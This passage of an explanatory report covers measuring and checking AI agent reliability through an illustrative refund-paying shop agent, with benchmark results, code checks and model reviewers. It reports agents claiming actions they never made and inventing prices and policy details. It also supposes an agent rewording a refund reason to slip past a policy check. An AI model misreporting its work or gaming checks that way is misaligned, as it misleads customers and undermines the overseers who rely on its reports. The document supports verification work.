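Over the two years, this score rose much less than accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues found moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. The final version of the study added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All four were noticeably more accurate, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The dashboard does not yet cover Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

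Accuracy and reliability are scored on different scales on Princeton's dashboard, which weakens the comparison between them. Accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, and reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. An agent that fails every task is perfectly consistent, so even a very poor agent has a reliability score well above zero. Most of the 15 agents also score above 0.9 for robustness, which makes up a third of the reliability score, so they have little room to improve there.

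The separate metrics are more useful. Rabanser and colleagues describe outcome consistency as low, yet the three most accurate agents on the dashboard score between 0.81 and 0.87. The erratic agent, tested five times per task, would score about 0.49 on average. The leading agents are much closer to the steady agent than to the erratic one, although they still give mixed results on some tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

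Most agents handled failing tools well, but several lost about a fifth of their accuracy when someone reworded the task. A shop with a limited testing budget should probably spend more of it on reworded tasks than on tool failures, since its customers will phrase the same complaint in many ways. It should also check the amounts agents charge and refund, because errors in these were the most common violation on τ-bench for every model.

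The study tested one agent set-up per benchmark and used a language model to judge violations. The temperature was zero wherever the model allowed it, so an agent running at a higher temperature may be less consistent than the results suggest.

### Calibration and ranking

An agent's stated confidence can be useful in two ways, which need separate measurements. One is calibration, or how closely confidence matches success. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on 80% of the tasks on which it says it is 80% confident. To measure calibration, a team groups the runs by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and actual success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size.

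Good ranking means the agent is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. The usual measure, AUROC, is the share of all possible pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher confidence. A score of 1 means every success ranks above every failure, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Suppose two agents each process 100 refunds and get 70 right. One states 70% confidence every time. The other states 95% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong.

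| | Always states 70% | States 95% or 30% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average calibration gap | 0 points | 12.5 points |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Brier score | 0.79 | 0.97 |

The agent that always states 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the shop choose which refunds to examine. The other agent is less well calibrated, but the shop would find every mistake by examining the 30 refunds with the lowest confidence. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates successes from failures. It is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 for a success, 0 for a failure), averaged over all runs. Rabanser and colleagues subtract that average from 1 so that higher scores are better.

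They found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Ranking had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. On Princeton's dashboard, the most accurate agent, at 80%, has an AUROC of only 0.54. The three most accurate agents have Brier scores of 0.80 or 0.81, on a scale where higher is better. These agents would have scored about 0.83 or 0.84 by stating their own average success rate every time, so their individual confidence figures were on average worse than a constant.

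Poor calibration is the easier fault to fix. If the shop's own tests show that the agent is right 70% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, the shop can read "90%" as 70% from then on. Conversion doesn't help if the agent is equally confident in its good and bad refunds, so the shop should test whether the agent is more confident in the good ones before using confidence to decide when to call a person.

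### Right result, broken procedure

Suppose the refund agent pays the correct $40 but never confirms that the person writing is the customer who placed the order. A test that checks only the payment ledger counts this as a success. Cao and colleagues at the travel technology company Amadeus call it a corrupt success, meaning that the agent reaches the right end state but breaks a rule on the way.

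They ran three models on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, four times each. GPT-5 then read every transcript alongside the company policy and judged whether the agent met six conditions: it had to act within the policy, describe the policy truthfully to the customer, report data accurately, claim only actions it had taken, respect the customer's stated wishes, and answer the customer's questions. A success no longer counted if the agent failed any of these conditions.

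| Model and domain | Success | Success without violation | pass^4 | pass^4 without violation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 58% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 31% | 4% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 46% | 3% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 18% | 2% |

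Between 27% and 78% of the original successes were corrupt. In retail, Mistral-Large-3 had a higher plain success rate than Kimi-K2-Thinking, but a lower one once violations counted. The models also failed in different ways. Mistral-Large-3 often invented prices and flight details, while GPT-5 repeatedly promised to carry out an action the customer had confirmed, then never made the tool call.

Cao and colleagues manually checked all 131 corrupt successes from the airline tasks and confirmed 94% to 95% of them, depending on the model. In some of the rest, the judge had flagged harmless differences in wording, such as "forfeited" for "non-refundable". False alarms are therefore unlikely to explain the problem. But the check covered only flagged runs, so it doesn't measure how many violations the judge missed. GPT-5 also judged its own runs, which may have favoured it.

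The size of the problem depends heavily on which rules count. Cao and colleagues disqualify a run for any violation, whether a misstated policy or a forbidden refund. On τ-bench, Princeton's study looked for four kinds of violation: unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, missing identity checks and giving in to customers who try to get around the policy. The four most reliable agents on its dashboard, mostly newer models, committed violations in only 1% to 6% of tasks. For each test task, a company should therefore write down the right result and the steps that matter to it, and grade both.

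### Task length at 50% and at 80% success

A manager may also want to know how long a job an agent can handle. METR estimates this by timing skilled people on software tasks and then running each agent six times on each task. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time a person took. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. Both horizons measure the difficulty of the task by how long it takes a person, not how long the agent works on it.

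The horizon depends heavily on the percentage chosen. In May 2026 METR reported a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*, the same model's 80% horizon was a little over three hours. This source is second-hand and weak, but the method should produce a gap of this kind. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the true gap could be considerably larger.

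Even 80% is too low for paying refunds, but METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. A curve of the same type passing through 50% at 16 hours and 80% at 3 hours would reach 99% at about four minutes. This shows how fast the horizon can shrink as the required success rate rises, but four minutes is not a usable estimate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long hardly differ in difficulty for AI. The standard curve assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs, so it is least trustworthy in that range.

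Agents can succeed much less often on a company's real work than these horizons suggest. In October 2026 agents at OpenAI completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours the rate was 35%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that benchmark horizons badly overstate what agents can do in practice. The models and tasks differ, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but he is probably right that the horizons are too high. METR's tasks are self-contained and software can score them, whereas much real work depends on context and has no clear test of success. METR also reports that agents do substantially worse when graders judge the work as a whole.

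METR has since begun to test more open-ended work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents its newest evaluations, from November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review) reports that one task was to design new tests of AI. METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. An agent that does well on tasks with a clear answer may therefore do much worse on tasks that require judgment, and a company should test the two separately.

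### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the refund agent handles 300 test requests without a failure. Its true failure rate, f, could still be above zero. The chance of 300 successes in a row is (1 − f)^300, which is about 5% if f is 1%, and lower if f is higher. The shop can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most about 1%.

Statisticians call the general version the rule of three: if n trials produce no failures, the failure rate is probably no higher than 3/n. This limit comes from solving (1 − f)^n = 0.05 for the failure rate f, which gives f ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. Thirty trials without a failure support a limit of 10%, and 3,000 support 0.1%. One failure in 300 trials raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%, and two raise it to about 2.1%. A perfect score on the 26 airline tasks would still be consistent with a failure rate of about 11%.

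The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the agent's future work. Repeated runs of one request may not be independent. If the shop runs 60 requests five times each, it has 300 results. But if the agent always succeeds on a request it has succeeded on once, the extra runs add no evidence about its failure rate, and the 60 requests support an upper limit of 5%. To establish a lower rate, the shop needs more requests that differ from each other, though repeated runs do show how consistent the agent is on each one. The shop also has to restart the count after any change to the model, the instructions or the tools.

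An upper limit of 1% on the error rate may still be too high. At that rate, an agent that pays 1,000 refunds a week gets about 10 of them wrong. For rare disasters, testing alone can't provide enough evidence. Rabanser and colleagues cite the American aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which by the rule of three would take three billion hours without such an error to demonstrate. The shop can't run enough trials to prove that its agent will never send $50,000 to a stranger, but it can set a maximum payment that the agent cannot exceed.

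## Checking an action with ordinary code before it takes effect

A payment limit works because ordinary software enforces it, regardless of how the agent arrived at the amount. The program that runs the agent can check every tool call this way before executing it. Some checks need only the call itself and take microseconds, while others need a database, a written policy or support from the payment system.

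### Seven checks on one refund

When the refund agent decides to pay for the cracked kettle, it outputs a short structured record. (The shop is still an illustration.)

```
{
  "tool": "pay_refund",
  "order": "58213",
  "item": "kettle",
  "reason": "damaged",
  "amount": 40.00
}
```

The table lists seven checks on this record, ordered from the fewest resources required to the most. Each check after the first stops the wrong call that passed the previous one.

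| Check | Wrong call that it stops | Wrong call that it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Format and type | The amount is "forty dollars" | The amount is 50,000 |
| Allowed values | The amount is 50,000, above the limit of 200 | The order number doesn't exist |
| Existence of the order | The order number doesn't exist | The amount is 100 for a $40 kettle |
| Recomputation of the amount | The amount is 100 for a $40 kettle | The kettle arrived 45 days ago |
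| Policy conditions | The kettle arrived 45 days ago | The payment tool now reads 40 as 40 cents |
| Dry run | The payment tool now reads 40 as 40 cents | The payment system will pay twice |
| Comparison before and after | The payment system pays twice | The customer dropped the kettle herself |

The checks on format and allowed values need only the record and a schema, a machine-readable description of which fields a record must have and what each may contain. The next three checks look up the order, so they need a database query and someone who can turn the policy into rules. Recomputation works only if the price comes from the shop's own records. If the program took the price from the agent's messages, the check would pass even if the agent had invented the price.

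In a dry run, the payment system works out what it would do without moving any money. Not every system offers this, and the real payment can still go differently. For the last check, software compares the relevant balances before and after the change. In a database, this check can run before the change takes effect, because the database can make the change provisionally and undo it if the check fails. This isn't possible with a card payment, which is sent outside the shop immediately.

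### Constrained decoding

Software can prevent the model from writing a malformed record instead of rejecting it afterward, a technique called constrained decoding. Before the model picks each token, the software works out which tokens could still lead to a record that fits the schema and sets the probability of all others to zero. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offer it, according to *ExtractBench* (2026). Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, for example, guarantees that an agent's tool calls match the schema.

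The software then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. If A is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability of an allowed token is

p′(token) = p(token) / (sum of p over all tokens in A)

Suppose, for illustration, that the refund agent is about to write the amount. It gives a 70% probability to a quotation mark, which would start "40" as text, 18% to the number 40 and 12% to the number 100. The schema requires a number, so the software removes the quotation mark. The number 40 now has a probability of 60% (18/30), and 100 has 40%. This guarantees that the record contains a number, but it raises the chance of overpaying from 12% to 40% if the model would always have written 40 after the quotation mark.

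Constraints still often help small models. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. Constraints raised the share of outputs that fitted the schema to 100% for every model, from between 79% and 100% without them. The content usually became more accurate too, partly because the models wrote prices as numbers instead of text. But on a task that called for a web search and then an email, the smallest model requested only the search, and its output passed because the schema required at least one call, not both. Another model made both calls but wrote "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." as the body of the email.

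Large models rarely get the format wrong. For *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) had 21 models extract data from texts into structured records. GPT-5.4's output fitted the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values were correct, and it got every value in a record right only 47% of the time. The scoring was strict, with "United States" counted as wrong where the answer key had "American". The researchers also work for a company whose own model is in the ranking. Even so, a team that checks only whether records fit the schema would badly overestimate how many are correct.

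Whether constraints make answers worse is less clear. *The Format Tax* (2026) tested six open models on reasoning tasks and found that constraints raised the share of well-formed answers from 56% to 92%, while accuracy fell slightly, from 57.3% to 55.7%. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, found a much larger loss when a model with 1.5 billion parameters had to turn 200 requests into calendar entries. Every entry was valid both when the prompt merely asked for the right format and when a strict schema enforced it, but the share of correct entries fell from 91.5% with the prompt alone to 48% with the schema. Nearly all the errors were in the duration (one 30-minute meeting was entered as 180 minutes), which suggests that the loss was particular to that model and schema. Ray advises letting the model reason freely and imposing the format only at the end, which is sensible anyway because it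 has little downside.

A schema can also rule out the right answer. If the model must pick from a list of tools and none fits, it has to pick a wrong one unless the list includes "none". Even with that option, it may still pick a wrong one. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, restricted small models' answers to ten tool names plus "None". In four of six combinations of model and language, the models declined less often when no tool fit than they did when answering freely, by up to 29.5 percentage points. The same restriction improved their choices when one of the tools did fit.

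The companies' constrained modes also can't fully guarantee a record's form. *ExtractBench* found that they support only part of the schema language and, on large, deeply nested schemas, could produce fewer valid records than a plain request. The program should therefore validate the finished record as well.

### Shell commands

Coding agents act mainly by editing files and running shell commands (typed instructions to a computer). In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested whether quick code checks can stop faulty commands before they run.

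The command benchmark contains 9,930 commands for 482 tools. One-fifth are valid commands from a human-maintained collection. Althoubi made the rest by naming a program that doesn't exist, garbling the syntax, or adding an invalid option in long or short form. (Options are additions such as "-r" that change what a command does.) The verifier checks the syntax with the shell's own parser, looks up whether the computer has the program, and compares each option with the tool's help text to see whether it exists.

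Together, the checks caught 95.8% of the invalid commands, with a false-alarm rate of 10.0%, and typically took under three milliseconds per command. The syntax and program checks alone caught half of the invalid commands with no false alarms. All 198 false alarms came from the options check, which rejected valid options it failed to find in the help text. When Althoubi made this check skip the most ambiguous kind of option, the false-alarm rate fell to 7.0%. The catch rate stayed the same, but it could not have fallen, because none of the invented errors had that form.

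The catch rate also overstates how well the verifier works. To confirm that commands were invalid, Althoubi used the same parser, the same kind of lookup and the same help texts as the verifier, despite describing the benchmark as free of circularity. The verifier was therefore certain to score perfectly on garbled syntax and missing programs. The false-alarm rate is better evidence, since the valid commands came from elsewhere.

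Real agents also make far fewer such errors. Althoubi collected 42 commands from a Claude model, and all of them were valid. If 2% of an agent's commands were invalid, about five in six stops would be false alarms at the benchmark's rates. Althoubi's remedy is to block a command only if it fails the syntax or program check, and to warn about a suspicious option without stopping the agent. A correctly typed command to delete the wrong folder would still pass every check.

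### Action formats that fail loudly

Althoubi's results on code edits are more useful to anyone designing an agent's tools. The experiment used 640 edits to 224 Python files, with the correct result of each edit fixed in advance. Someone else may change a file after an agent reads it and before the agent's edit arrives. Althoubi imitated this by changing the indentation or by adding or removing lines above the edit, then applied each edit in several formats.

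| How the edit identifies its place | Correct, file unchanged | Correct, file changed | Silently wrong, file changed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Quoted text, exact match | 100% | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quoted text, ignoring spacing | 100% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Quoted text, approximate match | 100% | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Standard diff with surrounding lines | 100% | 37.5–53.6% | 0% |
| Line numbers | 100% | 0% | 99.1% |

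When the lines in a file had shifted by one, edits placed by line number corrupted 99.1% of files but reported success, because the numbered line almost always still exists, whatever it now contains. An edit that quotes the text it replaces fails visibly if the text isn't there, and the agent can read the file again and retry. Even in unchanged files, edits placed by function name changed the wrong function in 12.7% of cases because two functions had the same name.

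Even exact matching made silent errors in 2.0% of cases when the software applying the edits accepted the first of several matching passages instead of rejecting the edit. Approximate matching is a worse compromise than the table suggests, because its silent error rate rose to 39% for edits that changed more than one place in a file. Althoubi also built a stricter version that rejects an edit if the quoted text is too short, fits two places exactly, or has no approximate match that is clearly better than the next best. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but in changed files it applied only 51% of single-place edits, compared with 98% for ordinary approximate matching.

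The shop can design its payment tool along the same lines. A call to "refund item 2" refunds the toaster if someone has reordered the list. If the call must include the item's name, price and currency, the tool can compare them with the order and refuse when they don't match. The shop can also require a claim number that the payment system accepts only once, so that a repeated request causes an error instead of a second payment. The agent has to try again after each refusal, but that is worthwhile wherever a silent error would be worse than a retry.

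### Turning a written policy into checks

The shop's refund policy is short enough for a programmer to turn into code by hand. For longer policies, *Think Before You Act* (2026) presents JevAct, a system in which a language model writes the code in advance. For each tool that changes records, Claude Opus 4.6 writes a Python function, a list of yes/no questions, and a rule that combines the answers. The rule is necessary because policies contain alternatives. For example, an airline might allow a cancellation if the customer booked within the last 24 hours or has a business-class ticket.

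Before a call takes effect, the function compares it with the results of earlier lookups. It can calculate that a gold member travelling alone in economy gets three free bags, so a call that charges her for one of her two bags is wrong. Checking whether she confirmed the change requires reading the conversation, so a separate model called Kev estimates the probability that the answer to each such question is "yes". Only a probability of 5% or less counts as a "no". If a check fails, the agent receives the reasons and can revise its call.

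At first, the generated code raised false alarms on 11.3% of correct calls, in one case because it mistook an error message for a customer record. After Claude reviewed a sample of flagged calls and repaired the code, the rate fell to 1.4%.

The researchers tested JevAct on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, running each task three times. The results were mixed:

| Agent | pass^3 without JevAct | pass^3 with JevAct |
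|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | 36% | 46% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 42% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 74% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68% | 66% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 48% | 44% |

Each task is worth two points, so only GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b improved by more than two tasks. On telecom tasks, where JevAct also checks whether the agent is giving up too early, all eight agents improved. But when a different model played the customer, that gain disappeared.

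Most of the benefit on airline tasks seems to come from ordinary code. In a single trial with GPT-4.1, the agent succeeded on 50% of tasks without checks, 57% with Kev's questions alone, 68% with code alone and 72% with the full system, which uses both. The difference between code alone and the full system is two tasks, which could be luck. Sending every call back once, unchecked, did not help GPT-4.1. But for gpt-oss-120b, sending calls back at random helped as much as the full system, so that agent may have gained mainly from a second attempt.

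JevAct lets an agent revise a call twice and then executes the next version without checking it. This keeps the agent from getting stuck, but a shop should not copy it for payments. A refund that has failed the check twice should wait for a person. An agent that keeps trying might also use the error messages to work out what to change, such as replacing "changed her mind" with "damaged".

### Correct-looking steps in a wrong chain

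Code can also check the intermediate results of an agent's search. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) reports a pilot of such a system on questions that require four linked facts. The agent, a small model with 8 billion parameters, could search 20 paragraphs. Without checks, it never answered. It used up its 12 steps or, when the limit was removed, repeated the same tool call until the provider cut it off. With code checks, it answered correctly in eight of ten runs and declined to answer in the other two.

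This is weak evidence. The ten runs covered five questions, and the second run of each exactly repeated the first, so the result is effectively four out of five. The version with checks also blocked repeats of an identical action, which alone could explain the difference. Across the pilot's 47 runs, code checks led to eight of the nine corrections and a model reviewer led to one.

In one of the failures, the question asked for the son of the navigator who had explored, for England, the eastern coast of the continent where Ignacio Esparza was born. The agent correctly found a birthplace in Mexico, then named the wrong navigator, and from him arrived at James Cook. Each answer was the right type and appeared in a paragraph the agent had retrieved, so each passed its check. The steps did not fit together, though, because one that needed a region received a person. Afoud and Wu suggest a check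 that compares what one step produces with what the next one needs, but they have not built it.

### Checking citations, figures and code

A program can also check some of the claims in a report written by an agent. It can look up each citation in an authoritative source, such as the court's records for a judgment or the publishers' registry for a scientific paper. If the entry exists, the program compares the names, date and title, and searches the cited document for any quotations. This catches invented cases, real case numbers with the wrong parties, and made-up quotations. Someone still has to read each case, because the check won't detect a real one that decided the opposite of what the agent claims.

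The source used to check a citation has to be independent of the agent and of the web pages the agent has read, because an invented citation can spread, as the fake case in Westlaw and Lexis did. A failed lookup doesn't prove fabrication, since the document may be too new for the registry or the agent may have mistyped a real reference. The program should therefore hold the citation for a person to review instead of deleting it.

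The program checks figures by repeating the calculation from the original data. If the refund agent reports that claims rose 25%, from 80 to 104, the program finds that the increase is 30%. It would miss an error if the agent took both numbers from the wrong month and the program used the same month. It is safer for the agent to write the database query and for software to run it and insert the result into the text. The agent then can't miscopy a number, and a reviewer can check in the query which month it covers.

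Software is easier to check because a program can run it. Afoud and Wu give the example of a fault that makes timestamps lose their time zone. The repair has to pass a new test for that fault, and all the older tests have to keep passing, because a change can pass the new test but break three older ones that rely on the old format. Even a change that passes every test may not fix the fault.

### Errors that nobody specified

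Code checks cover only what someone has specified, and tests are usually incomplete. If the only test of a refund program is that a damaged kettle gets a $40 refund, a program that refunds $40 for everything will pass. In *Think Before You Act*, 42 of 101 wrong calls on airline tasks failed none of the questions that Claude had derived from the policy, because the questions covered the airline's rules and not what the customer had asked for. Even with the questions available, Kev flagged only 32 of the 101 wrong calls, along with 2 of 159 correct ones.

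A shop can narrow this gap by listing the actions it permits instead of those it forbids. The program then holds any action the list's author did not foresee, which a list of forbidden actions would let through. An incomplete list of permitted actions therefore causes false alarms rather than missed errors. Althoubi's options check uses such a list, and its false alarms came from valid options missing from it. Rules that cover every case also protect better than examples do. The rule "Total refunds on an order never exceed what the customer paid" applies even to orders nobody has thought of, and a test program can check it on thousands of random orders.

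Developers can also add checks as they discover new errors. In the VReAct pilot, the agent once gave a literal placeholder as its answer. The answer passed all seven code checks, but a model reviewer caught the error. Afoud and Wu then wrote a three-line code check for it. They recommend using a model reviewer during development and, where possible, writing a code check for each error it repeatedly catches.

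Incomplete checks are still worth having, because most use few resources and those that seldom raise false alarms rarely get in the agent's way. But passing them doesn't prove that an action is right. A $40 refund satisfies every rule in the policy, but it is a mistake if the customer wanted a new kettle instead, and only a person or model that understands her message can detect that.

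## Having a second model review the work

A model reviewer can object when an agent refunds a customer who wanted a new kettle instead. It can also approve a wrong refund or object to a correct one. How often it makes either mistake depends on how the shop sets it up.

### Five choices

The shop has to decide five things:

1. What the reviewer reads. It needs the work itself, here the proposed refund. The shop can add the requirements (the policy and the customer's message), the evidence (the order record) and the agent's reasoning. Without the requirements, the reviewer can only notice refunds that look odd. The reasoning may help with a complicated case, but it may also talk the reviewer into the agent's mistake.
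2. Which model does the reviewing. It can be the agent's own model in the same conversation, the same model in a new session, or a different model.
3. Whether the reviewer has tools. Without them, it can only judge the text it receives. With them, it can look up the order itself.
4. What it returns. A yes or no is easy to act on, a score lets the shop set its own threshold, and a list of errors helps the agent repair them. The reviewer also needs a way to say that it can't tell.
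5. What happens after a rejection. The agent can revise its proposal, a person can take over, or the run can end.

If the shop lets the agent revise rejected refunds, it needs to limit retries. If the reviewer stops 80% of wrong refunds and its verdicts are independent, an agent that submits the same wrong refund up to three times will get it approved about half the time.

### Self-review in the same conversation

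The simplest reviewer is the agent itself, asked to check its work before it finishes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Huang and colleagues that models became less accurate when they tried to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) notes that in such tests, models change right answers into wrong ones at least as often as they correct wrong ones. It also cites a survey that found self-correction works when the model gets reliable outside feedback, such as a failed test, or when checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

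If a model misreads something and then reviews its work in the same conversation, its input still contains the misreading and the argument for it. The model has no new information, so it has little reason to change its answer except that someone has asked it to.

A model that reviews its own work in a new session no longer has the earlier conversation in its context, but it still has the same biases. Pavlíček and colleagues cite evidence that models favour their own text, at least when judging summaries, and that a model acting as a judge gives higher scores to models that make similar mistakes to its own. A reviewer model from another developer should be less biased in these ways, although different models also share many errors.

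### A new session or a different model

Song compared these options on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6: ten Python programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. Each contained five planted errors (150 in total), such as a wrong fact, a contradiction or a missing function. The reviewers were Claude itself, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. Song ran each of ten kinds of review 90 times, for 900 sessions in total, and used software to match the reviewers' findings to the planted errors.

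The table shows the reviews in which the prompt contained the work but not the original request. (In the same conversation, Claude could still see the request.)

| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Findings that match a planted error |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 27.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 29.2% |
| Claude, same conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| Claude, new session | 27.1% | 31.5% |
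| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.9% | 34.2% |
| Claude, same conversation, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% |

In a new session, Claude found about as many errors as it did in the original conversation, with somewhat fewer unmatched findings, and the overall difference was not significant. Asking for another review in the same conversation gave the worst results, partly because the prompt told Claude to concentrate on points it had not raised before. Flash did no better than Claude, so there was no benefit in using a cheap model just because it was a different one.

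One new Claude session plus one GPT-5.4 review found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two new Claude sessions found 64 (42.7%). This suggests that the two models catch different errors, but GPT-5.4 may simply be the better reviewer, since a single GPT-5.4 review also found 64. In a comparison covering 145 of the errors, the mixed pair found 82 and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a gap that could be due to chance. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro to the mixed pair as a third reviewer raised the share of errors found only to 58.0%.

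The best partner may depend on the work. Claude did better than the outside models on code but worse than all of them on the tutorials. Song did not test whether these differences were significant.

More than two-thirds of the findings matched no planted error. Some may have been real defects that existed before Song planted any, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. But in 136 of the outside models' 1,995 unmatched findings, the reviewer appears to have called a tool or feature non-existent because it had no information about it. A team that uses recent software should expect such false alarms, and a reviewer that can search the documentation should raise fewer of them.

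The study is a single-author preprint that hasn't been formally peer reviewed. The 56.7% comes from Claude's best run, in which Claude alone found 56 errors, compared with 37 and 29 in its other two runs. Mixed pairs from other runs found as few as 44.7%. The matching software relied partly on Korean keywords, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the best run were in English, so it may have missed some of Claude's correct findings. Song couldn't check the records of Claude's reviews against Claude's original output. Song also excluded one run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the files. When Song repeated the comparison on another benchmark's published results, mixing models made no detectable difference. Using a capable reviewer from another developer is still sensible, but the study doesn't establish that the difference between models is what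 helps.

### Larger models and more roles

Larger models were not better reviewers when Pavlíček and colleagues gave open models 300 claims to check. Each claim came with a fixed set of passages, some relevant and some written for other claims, so no reviewer had an advantage in finding evidence. A model with 9 billion parameters was right on 186 claims (62%), and one from the same family with 27 billion was right on 156 (52%). The larger models gave no verdict on many more claims, and the verdicts they did give were no more accurate.

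The researchers also built a procedure called a Tribunal, in which an advocate proposes quotations for or against the claim and a challenger looks for counter-evidence. Ordinary code checks that each quotation appears in the passage it cites. An auditor then judges what each quotation proves, without knowing which side proposed it or why. Code keeps only the quotations on which the proposer and auditor agree, and derives a verdict from them. If none remain, the Tribunal abstains.

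On its own, the Tribunal was right on only 153 to 164 claims because it abstained on almost half. Using it as a second stage, where its verdict replaced the 9-billion-parameter judge's whenever it didn't abstain, raised the number of correct verdicts from 186 to 195. But asking the same judge five times and taking the majority verdict gave 196 with a similar amount of computation, so the extra roles had no advantage over repetition.

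The Tribunal's verdicts were right 77% to 81% of the time, and using a larger auditor or one from another model family didn't make them more reliable. The models were small by current standards, and the sample contained extra claims with conflicting or insufficient evidence, so a leading model might behave differently. The shop should still try a small reviewer on its own refunds before paying for a large one.

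A reviewer's ability to abstain also needs testing. When Pavlíček and colleagues removed the relevant passages, the judges and the Tribunal still reached a verdict on 7% to 14% of claims. Some of the answers may have come from the models' training data, but a reviewer that relies on training data is of little use for checking a shop's order records.

### Requirements and executable evidence

A reviewer needs something to compare the work with. In *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification*, Zhang, Seedat and colleagues (2026) had a reviewer model rate each step taken by agents that diagnose patients from hospital records. Across 5,000 partial runs, the ratings significantly separated right diagnoses from wrong ones when the reviewer's input included the relevant clinical guideline, but not when the reviewer relied on its own knowledge.

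The full method combines ratings from several guidelines, converts them into a probability that the diagnosis is right, and runs extra checks on uncertain cases, such as comparing the diagnosis with similar diseases. It reached an AUROC above 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. The study covers only three diseases, all with established guidelines. The shop could likewise give the reviewer its refund policy instead of asking whether a refund "looks right".

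Even with good requirements, a reviewer that only reads can miss what the agent left out of its account. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, therefore had the reviewer run checks on the finished work. Their system goes through these steps:

1. One model turns the agent's record into a list of separate claims, such as "the program handles empty files".
2. Another lists what the task requires. It sees only the task and basic information about the starting state, so the agent can't quietly replace the goal with an easier one.
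3. A critic looks for requirements that are missing or too strict.
4. For each requirement, one model proposes a check, another runs it, and a third judges whether the result proves what it should.
5. Ordinary code combines the results into a verdict. A check that crashed or couldn't run never counts as a pass.

The system returns a certificate with the evidence for its verdict, so a person can repeat the checks.

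The researchers tested the reviewer on 445 recorded runs, five for each of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. For each task, the reviewer had to try to pick a successful run. It did so on 80 tasks, compared with 74 when the same model scored the runs from their transcripts. On 53 tasks the choice made no difference, because the five runs had all succeeded or all failed. On the other 36, the reviewer picked a successful run 30 times, compared with 24 for transcript scoring.

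The advantage over scoring in general is probably smaller. A published scoring method that used another model succeeded on about 78 of the 89 tasks. Sun and colleagues also count a task as a success if any of the top-ranked runs passed. This favours a system that sorts runs into a few categories, because it produces more ties than numerical scoring.

Executable checks can still fail. In two of the six misses, the checks relied on files the agent had produced. In two others, the reviewer read a requirement too literally and rejected the only successful run. In the last two, the reviewer couldn't run the decisive check, which in one case needed an unavailable image-recognition model.

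The most persuasive result comes from a single task, which asked for a fast program to compute a property of small matrices. The agent's program passed the official tests, which used only ordinary random numbers. The reviewer tried 4,083 inputs and found one, containing both very large and very small numbers, for which the program's answer failed the condition stated in the task. A counterexample like this is convincing because anyone can run the program on that input and see it fail.

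Sun and colleagues also let a working agent submit claims to the reviewer and receive its objections. With the reviewer, the agent completed 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks, up from 63, and 45 of 50 security tasks, up from 37. The agent ran only once on each task in each set-up, and took about ten times as long with the reviewer. The comparison did not adjust for the extra time and repeated attempts, which may explain some of the improvement.

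### A stopping rule for step-by-step scores

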